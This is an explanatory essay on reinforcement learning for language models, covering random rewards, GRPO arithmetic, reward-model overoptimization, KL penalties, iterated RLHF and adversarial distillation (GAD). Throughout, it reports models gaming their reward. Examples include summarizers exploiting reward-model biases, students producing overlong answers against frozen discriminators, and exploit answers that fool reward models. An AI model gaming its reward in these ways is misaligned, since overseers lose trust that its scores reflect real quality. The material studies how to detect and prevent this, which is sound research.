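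Their mathematics also doesn't explain why random rewards improve a strong model, though it can explain why they do little harm. The damage from random rewards is defined as the credit that correct answers should have received but did not. In a group of G answers with n correct, the average damage is n(G − n)/G, which is all the credit that correct answers would have received from an accurate reward. So random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model, and the gain must come from something other than the model's strength.

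The 2026 follow-ups disagree. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping its main explanation and adds that the gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorized answers as the explanation. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training entirely on labels verified to be wrong lowered accuracy, even though the model received 149% more reward than it did on clean data. The labels were the model's own mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* still called the question open because the studies had used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

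### The same model at different stages of pretraining

Qwen and Llama differ in more than their pretraining, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing copies of one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, saved at different points in its training. The copies therefore have the same architecture and size. Each got 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

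After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 0.4 points. After 3,896 billion tokens, they raised it by an average of 79.5 points, from a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points. Random rewards first produced a large gain in mid-training, a later phase with more carefully selected and task-focused text. Five billion tokens into that phase, they raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, and most of that gain came from four of the eight runs.

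That last figure is the best of twelve mid-training copies. The average effect of random rewards exceeded +10 points in only three of them and was as low as −11.8 in another. The effect of correct rewards is much stronger evidence about pretraining, because the gap between 0.4 and 79.5 points is far too large to be due to chance.

A further experiment suggests that the effect of random rewards depends on more than a model's current accuracy. Mao and colleagues took two copies of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, and trained both on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy reached up to 80% accuracy and the earlier one at most 9.5%. The average gains were much smaller, at 4.5 points for the later copy and 0.6 for the earlier one. Only the starting model differed, so it must account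 for the gap. The problems were new, so memorized answers cannot be the whole explanation either.

Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best random-reward run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Training apparently brought out a way of answering that the model had already learned, and the instruction was enough to trigger it.

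### Eight answers to one question

Correct rewards had almost no effect on the earliest copy of OLMo-2, and GRPO's arithmetic can explain why. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a question, and each earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

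If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Now suppose one of the eight answers is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. The advantages add up to zero, but the right answer gets seven times the weight of each wrong one, which is enough to give the update a clear direction.

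The chance of getting such a mixed group depends on the model. If it answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% |

A policy gradient can only reinforce outputs the model already sometimes produces. The vanishing reward signal that held back SeqGAN still occurs today when every output in a group gets the same reward.

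Current systems deal with it partly by filtering. DAPO, an open-source training recipe from 2025, discards questions on which all answers in the group are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. This saves computation and keeps the updates at a steady size. Filtering does not help with questions the model never gets right, because DAPO discards those too.

### Why an accurate judge can still teach slowly

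Learned judges rarely give two answers exactly the same score, but nearly equal scores cause similar trouble. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient for a single prompt x:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

V(x) is the average reward of the model's answers to the prompt, L is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to changes in its weights. If the spread of rewards shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the limit shrinks by a factor of 100. The limit does not depend on the average reward, so a model gets as little guidance when all its answers are equally bad as when they are all perfect.

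Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-2 and T5 on seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning barely improved the model on those prompts. Higher learning rates, a different temperature and an entropy bonus did not adequately solve the problem. The most promising remedy was a short round of supervised fine-tuning. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for the later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

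The first stage of the RLHF pipeline therefore has to make good answers common enough to appear in the samples, and different enough in reward from the bad ones, but it doesn't have to teach the model to answer well.

A follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), applies the same reasoning to the reward model. People usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two answers in the right order. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of learning also depends on the distance between them. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still teach slowly if it gives similar scores to all the answers the generator is likely to write. The paper proves that a less accurate reward model can therefore be the better teacher. Which one is better also depends on the generator, because a reward model may score one generator's typical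 answers far apart and another's close together.

A dominant discriminator fits this description, because it is highly accurate but gives every generated text a probability close to zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes part of the problem. If a judge gives seven answers 0.50 and one answer 0.51, the advantages are −0.38 and 2.65, the same as if one answer had been right and seven wrong. But the division enlarges noise in the judge's scores as much as it enlarges small real differences.

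### How much of the difference pretraining can explain

Pretraining is plausibly necessary for RLHF to succeed. Mao and colleagues held the model's size, the reward and the training method fixed, and found that correct rewards went from nearly useless to highly effective as pretraining progressed. SeqGAN's generator was closer to the model early in pretraining than to the model later on.

This makes model size a less likely explanation, since 7 billion parameters were of little use after 34 billion tokens of training. But the later copy had seen about 115 times as much text and used correspondingly more computation. If "scale" includes data, the experiment cannot separate the effect of scale from that of pretraining.

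However, pretraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the better and worse results in the key comparisons both came from pretrained models. InstructGPT beat a supervised model that started from the same GPT-3, so the gain from reinforcement learning must have another cause. SeqGAN's method diverged even with a pretrained generator. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward produced no improvement on new data, while an informative reward produced a large one from the same starting point.

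Informative rewards may also do more than bring out abilities the starting model already has. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both the right answer and correct reasoning. Training with correct rewards raised this score at every K up to 1,024. With that many attempts, the starting model had many chances to produce any correct reasoning it was already capable of.

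None of these experiments used human preferences or a learned judge. A program that checks answers does not change during training, so it cannot come to favor long answers or copied sentences. Random rewards don't favor them either. Because their errors point in no particular direction, a pretrained model can sometimes train on them without getting worse. A discriminator makes systematic errors that a policy gradient will exploit, so a model that tolerates random rewards may still fail in GAN training.

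The mathematics results also show that researchers can easily credit the reward with what the starting model contributed. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that studies test several model families and include a run with spurious rewards as a control. The RLHF studies of 2019 to 2022 had no such control. Ziegler and colleagues came closest when they tried a classifier of product reviews in place of human choices. Nobody has reported how much of InstructGPT's gain over supervised fine-tuning would have remained with random rewards.

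## Reward model overoptimization: what a frozen judge and a KL penalty do

Unlike the errors in random rewards, a learned reward model's errors are systematic, so a policy gradient can exploit them. Several studies have measured how far a generator can raise a frozen judge's score before its output gets worse. Their results are evidence about two of the five explanations, the frozen judge and the KL penalty.

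### Where true quality peaks

Finding the point at which training starts to do harm takes human judgments of many versions of a model, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

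They optimized with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. They measured how far the generator had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

The gold score typically rose and then fell, even though the proxy's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

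Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

RL: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constants a and b (α and β in the original) depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and b determines how soon the proxy's errors undo the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula can't hold very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

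Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For RL, a − b · log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and the gain there is b · d. The table shows the results for round numbers chosen only for illustration.

| Method and constants | Gain at the peak | KL at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
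| Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.25 | 1.00 | 4 nats | 16 nats |
| RL, a = 1, b = 0.5 | 1.36 | 7.4 nats | 55 nats |
| RL, a = 1, b = 0.4 | 1.79 | 20 nats | 148 nats |

Under RL, a small decrease in b moves the gold score's peak a long way. Gao and colleagues could use one value of a for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the size grew. The generator's size mattered much less, though they tried only two sizes. The larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also about the same, so it was no better at exploiting the judge.

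### How much preference data helps

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

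Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the limit on the generator's KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons include at most 2M answers, and if quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is only about √(2 · log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

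The formula implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that data has sharply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. When the labels had no noise, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they do not show whether the law holds for a generator trained by policy gradient.

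A similar curve appears even without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on preference labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' RL formula also fits these models, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Overoptimization therefore seems to come from fitting a limited set of preferences and then relying on that fit too far from the data, whether the fit is in a reward model or the language model itself.

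### The same reversal with real people

Gao and colleagues use a gold model in place of human judges, and they acknowledge that their experiment cannot detect the gold model's own errors. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct. The highest-scoring of 1,000 was about a tornado. The proxy scored it nearly four times as high as the sponge, while the gold model scored it below zero. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model also scored that answer above the sponge.

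Stiennon and colleagues had already measured a similar curve with human labelers. They used PPO to train a series of summarizers against an earlier version of their reward model, with a different KL coefficient for each, and asked people to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

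The most heavily optimized summarizer in Stiennon and colleagues' study was 250 nats from its starting point, whereas the final models moved only 14 to 18. When this summarizer was given a Reddit post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All of its printed samples had the same structure, and nearly all ended with a plea such as "pls halp".

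A related test suggests that the pleas may have come from a bias in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one behind the bad summaries, scored the version with the added question higher 66% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter version did so only about 25% of the time. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models can withstand more optimization.

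Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found the same pattern in a chatbot (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They split their human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained the generator against only one of them. The two reward models' scores agreed early in training, but later the score used to train the generator rose above the other. This check is imperfect because two reward models can share mistakes.

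Some of their early chatbots also recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. These chatbots had reached the upper end of the harmlessness scores in the reward model's data, where it had little to learn from, but they could probably still improve on helpfulness. A single limit on KL would have been too loose for harmlessness and too tight for helpfulness.

### Why the judge wins in a GAN and loses in RLHF

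Text GANs usually had the opposite problem, discriminator dominance. A discriminator trains on the generator's latest output at every update, so any output that fools it soon becomes a training example of fake text. The discriminator also has the easier task, because one odd phrase can show that a text is fake, while the generator has to get every word right.

A frozen reward model gets no new examples, while the generator can be trained on its scores for hundreds of thousands of texts. If the reward model overrates some kind of text, a policy gradient can make that kind more common even if the generator at first produces it only occasionally. The training signal stays strong but points in the wrong direction, whereas under a dominant discriminator it vanishes. Someone who watches only the reward will think that training is going well.

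Noise in the reward model's scores is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves. Then the share of any gain in the proxy's score that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real, so optimization helps less than it appears to but never lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike any that the reward model trained on. For example, longer answers may really have been better in the training data, but this stops being true once answers are far longer than any in that data.

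Before the decline, however, a higher score does mean a better text, and RLHF gets its improvement in this period. SeqGAN seems to have had a similar but shorter period. When Yu and colleagues made many generator updates for each discriminator update, the results improved quickly before the rewards became misleading. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that RLHF's period lasted longer partly because its judges were large pretrained networks trained on many comparisons. If so, scale and pretraining matter for the judge as well as for the generator.

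### The KL penalty as a way of stopping early

Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the output varied and to keep it close to the reward model's training data. If the second effect explained RLHF's success, a penalty should increase the real improvement gained per nat of KL divergence from the starting model, by steering the generator away from the reward model's errors.

Gao and colleagues found no such benefit. Their other RL runs had no KL penalty, but in one experiment they compared several penalty strengths, using a generator and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given distance from the generator's starting point, a penalty raised the proxy score but didn't change the gold score. The penalty made the generator settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the run earlier would have.

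Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limited the size of each update, even in the runs without a penalty. Still, the result is compatible with the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got when they removed the penalty. If the penalty mainly decides where training stops, a run with neither a penalty nor an early stop will go past the peak.

Bai and colleagues used a very small KL penalty and wrote that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their KL coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A difference of 0.1 points between two answers corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

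### When a KL penalty cannot help

Under some conditions, a KL penalty offers no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the judge's score as true quality plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how rare very large errors are. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

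Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so one answer in a trillion scores above a million. If training makes the generator write such an answer once in every 100,000 attempts and changes nothing else, its average reward rises by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.00015 nats, because nearly all of its answers are the same as before. If the scores followed a bell curve, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than 0.02 standard deviations.

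If the extreme scores are errors, this generator gets a huge reward, incurs almost no penalty and is no better than the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They claim only that the penalty would not rule out such a solution, not that training would necessarily find it.

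Current reward models do not seem to be this fragile. Kwa and colleagues examined two, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model, would score very highly. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality can rise without limit as the penalty gets weaker. Gao and colleagues' curves turn downward instead, so the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality, as Kwa and colleagues also suspect. How well a KL penalty works therefore depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF succeeds.

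A generator has much less to exploit when a program can check its answers. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without a KL penalty. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so penalizing that movement makes no sense. To avoid reward hacking, *DAPO* also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from near zero to 50%.

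This is good evidence that large-scale training can work without the penalty, but it doesn't show that removing the penalty helped, because DAPO's step-by-step comparison of its techniques has no entry for the KL term. Loss of variety was also still a problem. In early runs with standard PPO and GRPO, the model's entropy fell quickly and its answers to some questions became nearly identical. To counter this, the researchers raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. The looser limit addressed one of Stiennon and colleagues' two reasons for a KL penalty, preserving variety, and the use of checked answers removed the other.

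### Refitting the judge between rounds

If a frozen judge becomes misleading, the natural remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain it. Stiennon and colleagues did this before their final training run. In nearly a quarter of the comparisons used to train their last reward models, at least one summary came from a model optimized against the previous reward models.

More than 8,000 of those comparisons were between two summaries from the same PPO-trained model. A discriminator would have learned only that both were fake. The preference label recorded which was better, so the new reward model could still learn to tell good summaries from bad ones among the generator's latest outputs.

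Bai and colleagues refitted the reward model regularly. They trained the best chatbot they could, had people compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new chatbot. To keep the answers varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the chatbot at once.

They also checked that the benefit did not come just from having more data. They tested two chatbots whose reward models were each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model's comparisons were of answers from the early models, while two thirds of the second's involved answers from improved models. People clearly preferred the second chatbot. But refitting the reward model got harder as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons from the early models but only 67% of those from the latest ones.

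Meta also refitted its reward models while developing its Llama 2 chatbots (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The paper's last author, Thomas Scialom, had led the work on ColdGANs three years earlier, when he and his colleagues dismissed human judgment as impractical.

How much should refitting help? Gao and colleagues extended their RL formula to k rounds of training, assuming that the constants stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up:

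R(d) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

This equals k times the gain from a single round of length d/k. If the formula held exactly, four rounds that each stop at the peak would produce four times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The generator had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human judges. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the generator had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest round's comparisons. As in Bai and colleagues' experiment, up-to-date comparisons helped even when their number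 did not increase.

The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the generator from the supervised model each round. Generators that continued from the previous round often could not unlearn what they had picked up from a bad reward model. In one version of the experiment, their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Even with the best method, the gains flattened after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained. The gain was well short of fourfold, but this result is not a strict test of the formula, because the generator restarted every round and its distances did not accumulate.

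These results suggest that freezing the judge is convenient within each round but becomes a problem over a whole project. RLHF does better when the judge is occasionally updated with new human preference labels, which weakens the claim that RLHF worked because its judge was frozen. The generator may still benefit from a target that stays fixed for a while. Wolf and colleagues' generators took 6,000 PPO steps between refits of the judge, whereas SeqGAN worked best when its discriminator changed after every generator update.

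### Adversarial training for reward models

Another approach is to make the judge harder to fool before training begins. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the judge. All eight failed badly on some kinds of exploit. The paper proposes editing the weights that produce the final score to make them less sensitive to features linked to the exploits.

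*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) instead trains reward models on deliberately altered answers. The alterations swap words, insert unrelated sentences, or use the reward model's own gradients to find token changes that raise the score. Training penalizes the reward model whenever the altered answer scores higher than the original. Training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against others, so the paper combines several. Generators trained against the resulting reward models moved less from their starting point, and a language model evaluator preferred their answers on two benchmarks of chatbot quality.

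Adv-RM, an earlier method that Tamber and colleagues describe, is closer to a GAN because it trains a second generator to produce bad answers that the reward model scores highly, and then trains the reward model on those answers. But its purpose is to improve the reward model, and it selects generated answers because they are bad, whereas a GAN's discriminator also marks down good generated answers.

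## GAD and RARO: large language models trained against a co-trained judge

No RLHF study from 2019 to 2022 replaced the reward model with a discriminator while keeping the pretrained generator and the KL penalty. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a November 2025 paper by Microsoft researchers, comes close to this with a method called GAD (generative adversarial distillation). GAD trains chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO and a small KL penalty, using training labels that record only which of two models wrote an answer. RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization) applies a similar method to models that reason before they answer. Both methods improved on supervised fine-tuning, so preference labels and a frozen judge are not strictly necessary. However, they needed safeguards against the failures that had occurred in text GANs.

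### How GAD works

Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. GAD's main teacher is GPT-5-Chat, which OpenAI offers only as a service that returns text, so the student cannot learn from the teacher's token probabilities. The usual approach is then supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's answers.

The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that already followed instructions. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, like a typical RLHF reward model. Training then has these steps:

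1. In a warmup, which lasts one pass through the data, the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's.
2. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
3. GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, with a KL coefficient β of 0.001.
4. The discriminator takes a training step on the pairwise loss −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), averaged over the eight answers.
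5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more passes through the data.

TextGAIL also trained its discriminator on pairs, but used a probability as the reward. GAD uses the raw score D, so two answers that are both obviously the student's can still get clearly different rewards.

GAD's reference texts, which GPT-5-Chat wrote, are also much better than what the students write, so labels that mark an answer's origin are a fair guide to its quality. OpenAI presumably used human preferences to train GPT-5-Chat, in which case its answers give the student some information about those preferences.

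### Scores against fine-tuning

GPT-4o graded each of the student's answers by first writing its own answer to the same prompt, then rating both from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o rates its own answer 8, a score of 49.2 corresponds to a rating of about 7.7 for the student, and 50.8 to about 8.3. The right half of the table shows average scores across three sets of prompts from other sources.

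| Student | LMSYS: before | LMSYS: SFT | LMSYS: GAD | Others: before | Others: SFT | Others: GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

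GAD beat fine-tuning for every student on every set of prompts, and the 14-billion-parameter student scored slightly higher than GPT-5-Chat, which got 51.7 on LMSYS. Human annotators compared three of the GAD students with the fine-tuned and untrained versions of the same models. In almost all comparisons, they preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time.

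GAD's gain in the scores GPT-4o gave may come partly from longer answers, since GPT-4o was instructed to consider the "level of detail". On LMSYS, the 14-billion-parameter student trained with GAD averaged 439 tokens, compared with 319 for the fine-tuned version and 329 for the teacher. An ideal discriminator would have discouraged this extra length, because it makes the student's answers easier to tell from the teacher's. The researchers also saved each model every 50 steps and reported the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths. This makes the reported scores somewhat optimistic and could hide a run that later went wrong.

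Other groups that reran GAD got mixed results. Ma and colleagues used three other language models as graders. Averaged over the four sets of prompts, GAD's lead over fine-tuning for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, depending on the grader, compared with about 1.7 in the original study. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the lead was between 1.1 and 2.4 points. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, also tried a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, which did slightly worse on LMSYS with GAD than with fine-tuning (42.6 against 43.0). The advantage therefore seems real for most students, but small and sensitive to the grader.

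### Why GAD can beat likelihood training

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that a text GAN indirectly maximizes likelihood, but their argument depends on the generator being expressive enough to correct whatever the discriminator detects. A small student model cannot fully reproduce GPT-5-Chat, and likelihood training and adversarial training produce different approximations of it.

Let p be the teacher's distribution over answers and q the student's. Maximum likelihood training minimizes KL(p ‖ q), which is large if the student gives little probability to something the teacher often writes. The ideal discriminator's score is log(p/q), up to a constant for each prompt. A policy gradient with that score as its reward follows

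E_q[ log(p/q) · ∇ log q ] = −∇ KL(q ‖ p),

because the remaining term, E_q[∇ log q], is zero. It therefore minimizes the KL divergence in the other direction, which is large if the student writes things the teacher would rarely write. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, so it follows this gradient only approximately.

The GAD paper illustrates the difference between likelihood and adversarial training with ten possible outputs. The teacher's distribution had several peaks, while the student could only produce a single bell curve. Likelihood training spread the student's curve over all the peaks, including the gaps between them, where the teacher puts little probability. Adversarial training moved the curve onto a part of the distribution it could match well. The adversarially trained student covers less of the teacher's variety, but its outputs are more like the teacher's.

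The results for the 14-billion-parameter student fit this account. Its fine-tuned version shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than its GAD version did, but GPT-4o scored the fine-tuned version lower. Fine-tuning apparently reproduced the teacher's phrasing better than the quality of its answers.

### Keeping the two networks balanced

The researchers changed one part of GAD at a time. The last column again averages the three other sets of prompts.

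| Student and version | LMSYS | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7B, full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B, no warmup for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B, no warmup for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B, with a 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 3B, full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B, ordinary loss instead of pairwise | 47.9 | 46.4 |
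| 3B, with a 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Without its warmup, the student wrote answers that the discriminator could easily tell from the teacher's, and the researchers blame this for the lower scores. This is a milder form of the discriminator dominance that troubled earlier text GANs. When only the discriminator skipped its warmup, its scores were too uninformative to help, and the student did no better than with fine-tuning alone. Using the ordinary loss also removed most of the gain, as it had in TextGAIL.

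Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model let the generator improve for longer before its true quality fell. But in GAD, making the discriminator at least twice as large did not help either student and lowered the smaller one's score by about a point. Extra capacity helps a frozen reward model because it has to stay accurate as the generator changes. A discriminator that retrains at every step needs it less, and a bigger one may separate the two sources too easily.

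### What happened when the judge was frozen

GAD also directly tests whether RLHF worked because its judge was frozen. The researchers fine-tuned a student for one pass through the data, then paused its training. They trained a discriminator on the student's answers for two passes, froze it, and used it as the reward to train the student further with GRPO. In the comparison run, the student and discriminator warmed up together for one pass, then trained against each other for two.

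After about 300 steps, the student trained against the frozen discriminator was exploiting it. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average, and no longer resembled the teacher's. The run with the co-trained discriminator showed no sign of reward hacking in all of its roughly 2,400 training steps, including warmup. SeqGAN also did worse when Yu and colleagues held its discriminator fixed for longer.

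*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* shows how this can happen. Its frozen discriminator, which also drove answers far from human lengths, could use only an answer's length and five topics. Ignoring interactions between topics and length, one version added 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ² to an answer's score, where ℓ is the length divided by 2,048 tokens. An answer of 512 tokens gains about 0.8, and one of 1,536 tokens gains about 3.5. The difference of 2.7 multiplies the odds that the discriminator classifies the answer as human by about 14. Longer answers were more typical of people in the discriminator's training data, but the score keeps rising with length long after the generator has passed the human average. With online updates, the overlong answers become new examples of machine text, and the weight on length falls.

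Two studies using math problems make similar comparisons. In *Cooper* (2025), a model trained against a fixed reward model collapsed around step 120. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, fell from 58% to below 52% while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the researchers updated the reward model during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, found that a fixed judge was still useful. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer and added a discriminator's scores for short stretches of its reasoning. On the 2024 AIME competition, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 56.3% of the problems with the correctness reward alone, 58.6% with a fixed discriminator added and 61.3% with a co-trained one. The difference between the fixed and co-trained discriminators is less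 than one problem out of 30, although it is an average over many runs. The reward for correct answers probably limited how much the model could exploit the fixed discriminator.

| Study | Measure | Frozen judge | Co-trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* | Behaviour in training | Answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps | No sign of reward hacking |
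| *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* | Distance from human answer lengths, as a share of 2,048 tokens | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| *Cooper* | MATH500 accuracy | Fell from 58% to below 52% | 58.05% |
| Liu and colleagues | AIME 2024 accuracy | 58.6% | 61.3% |

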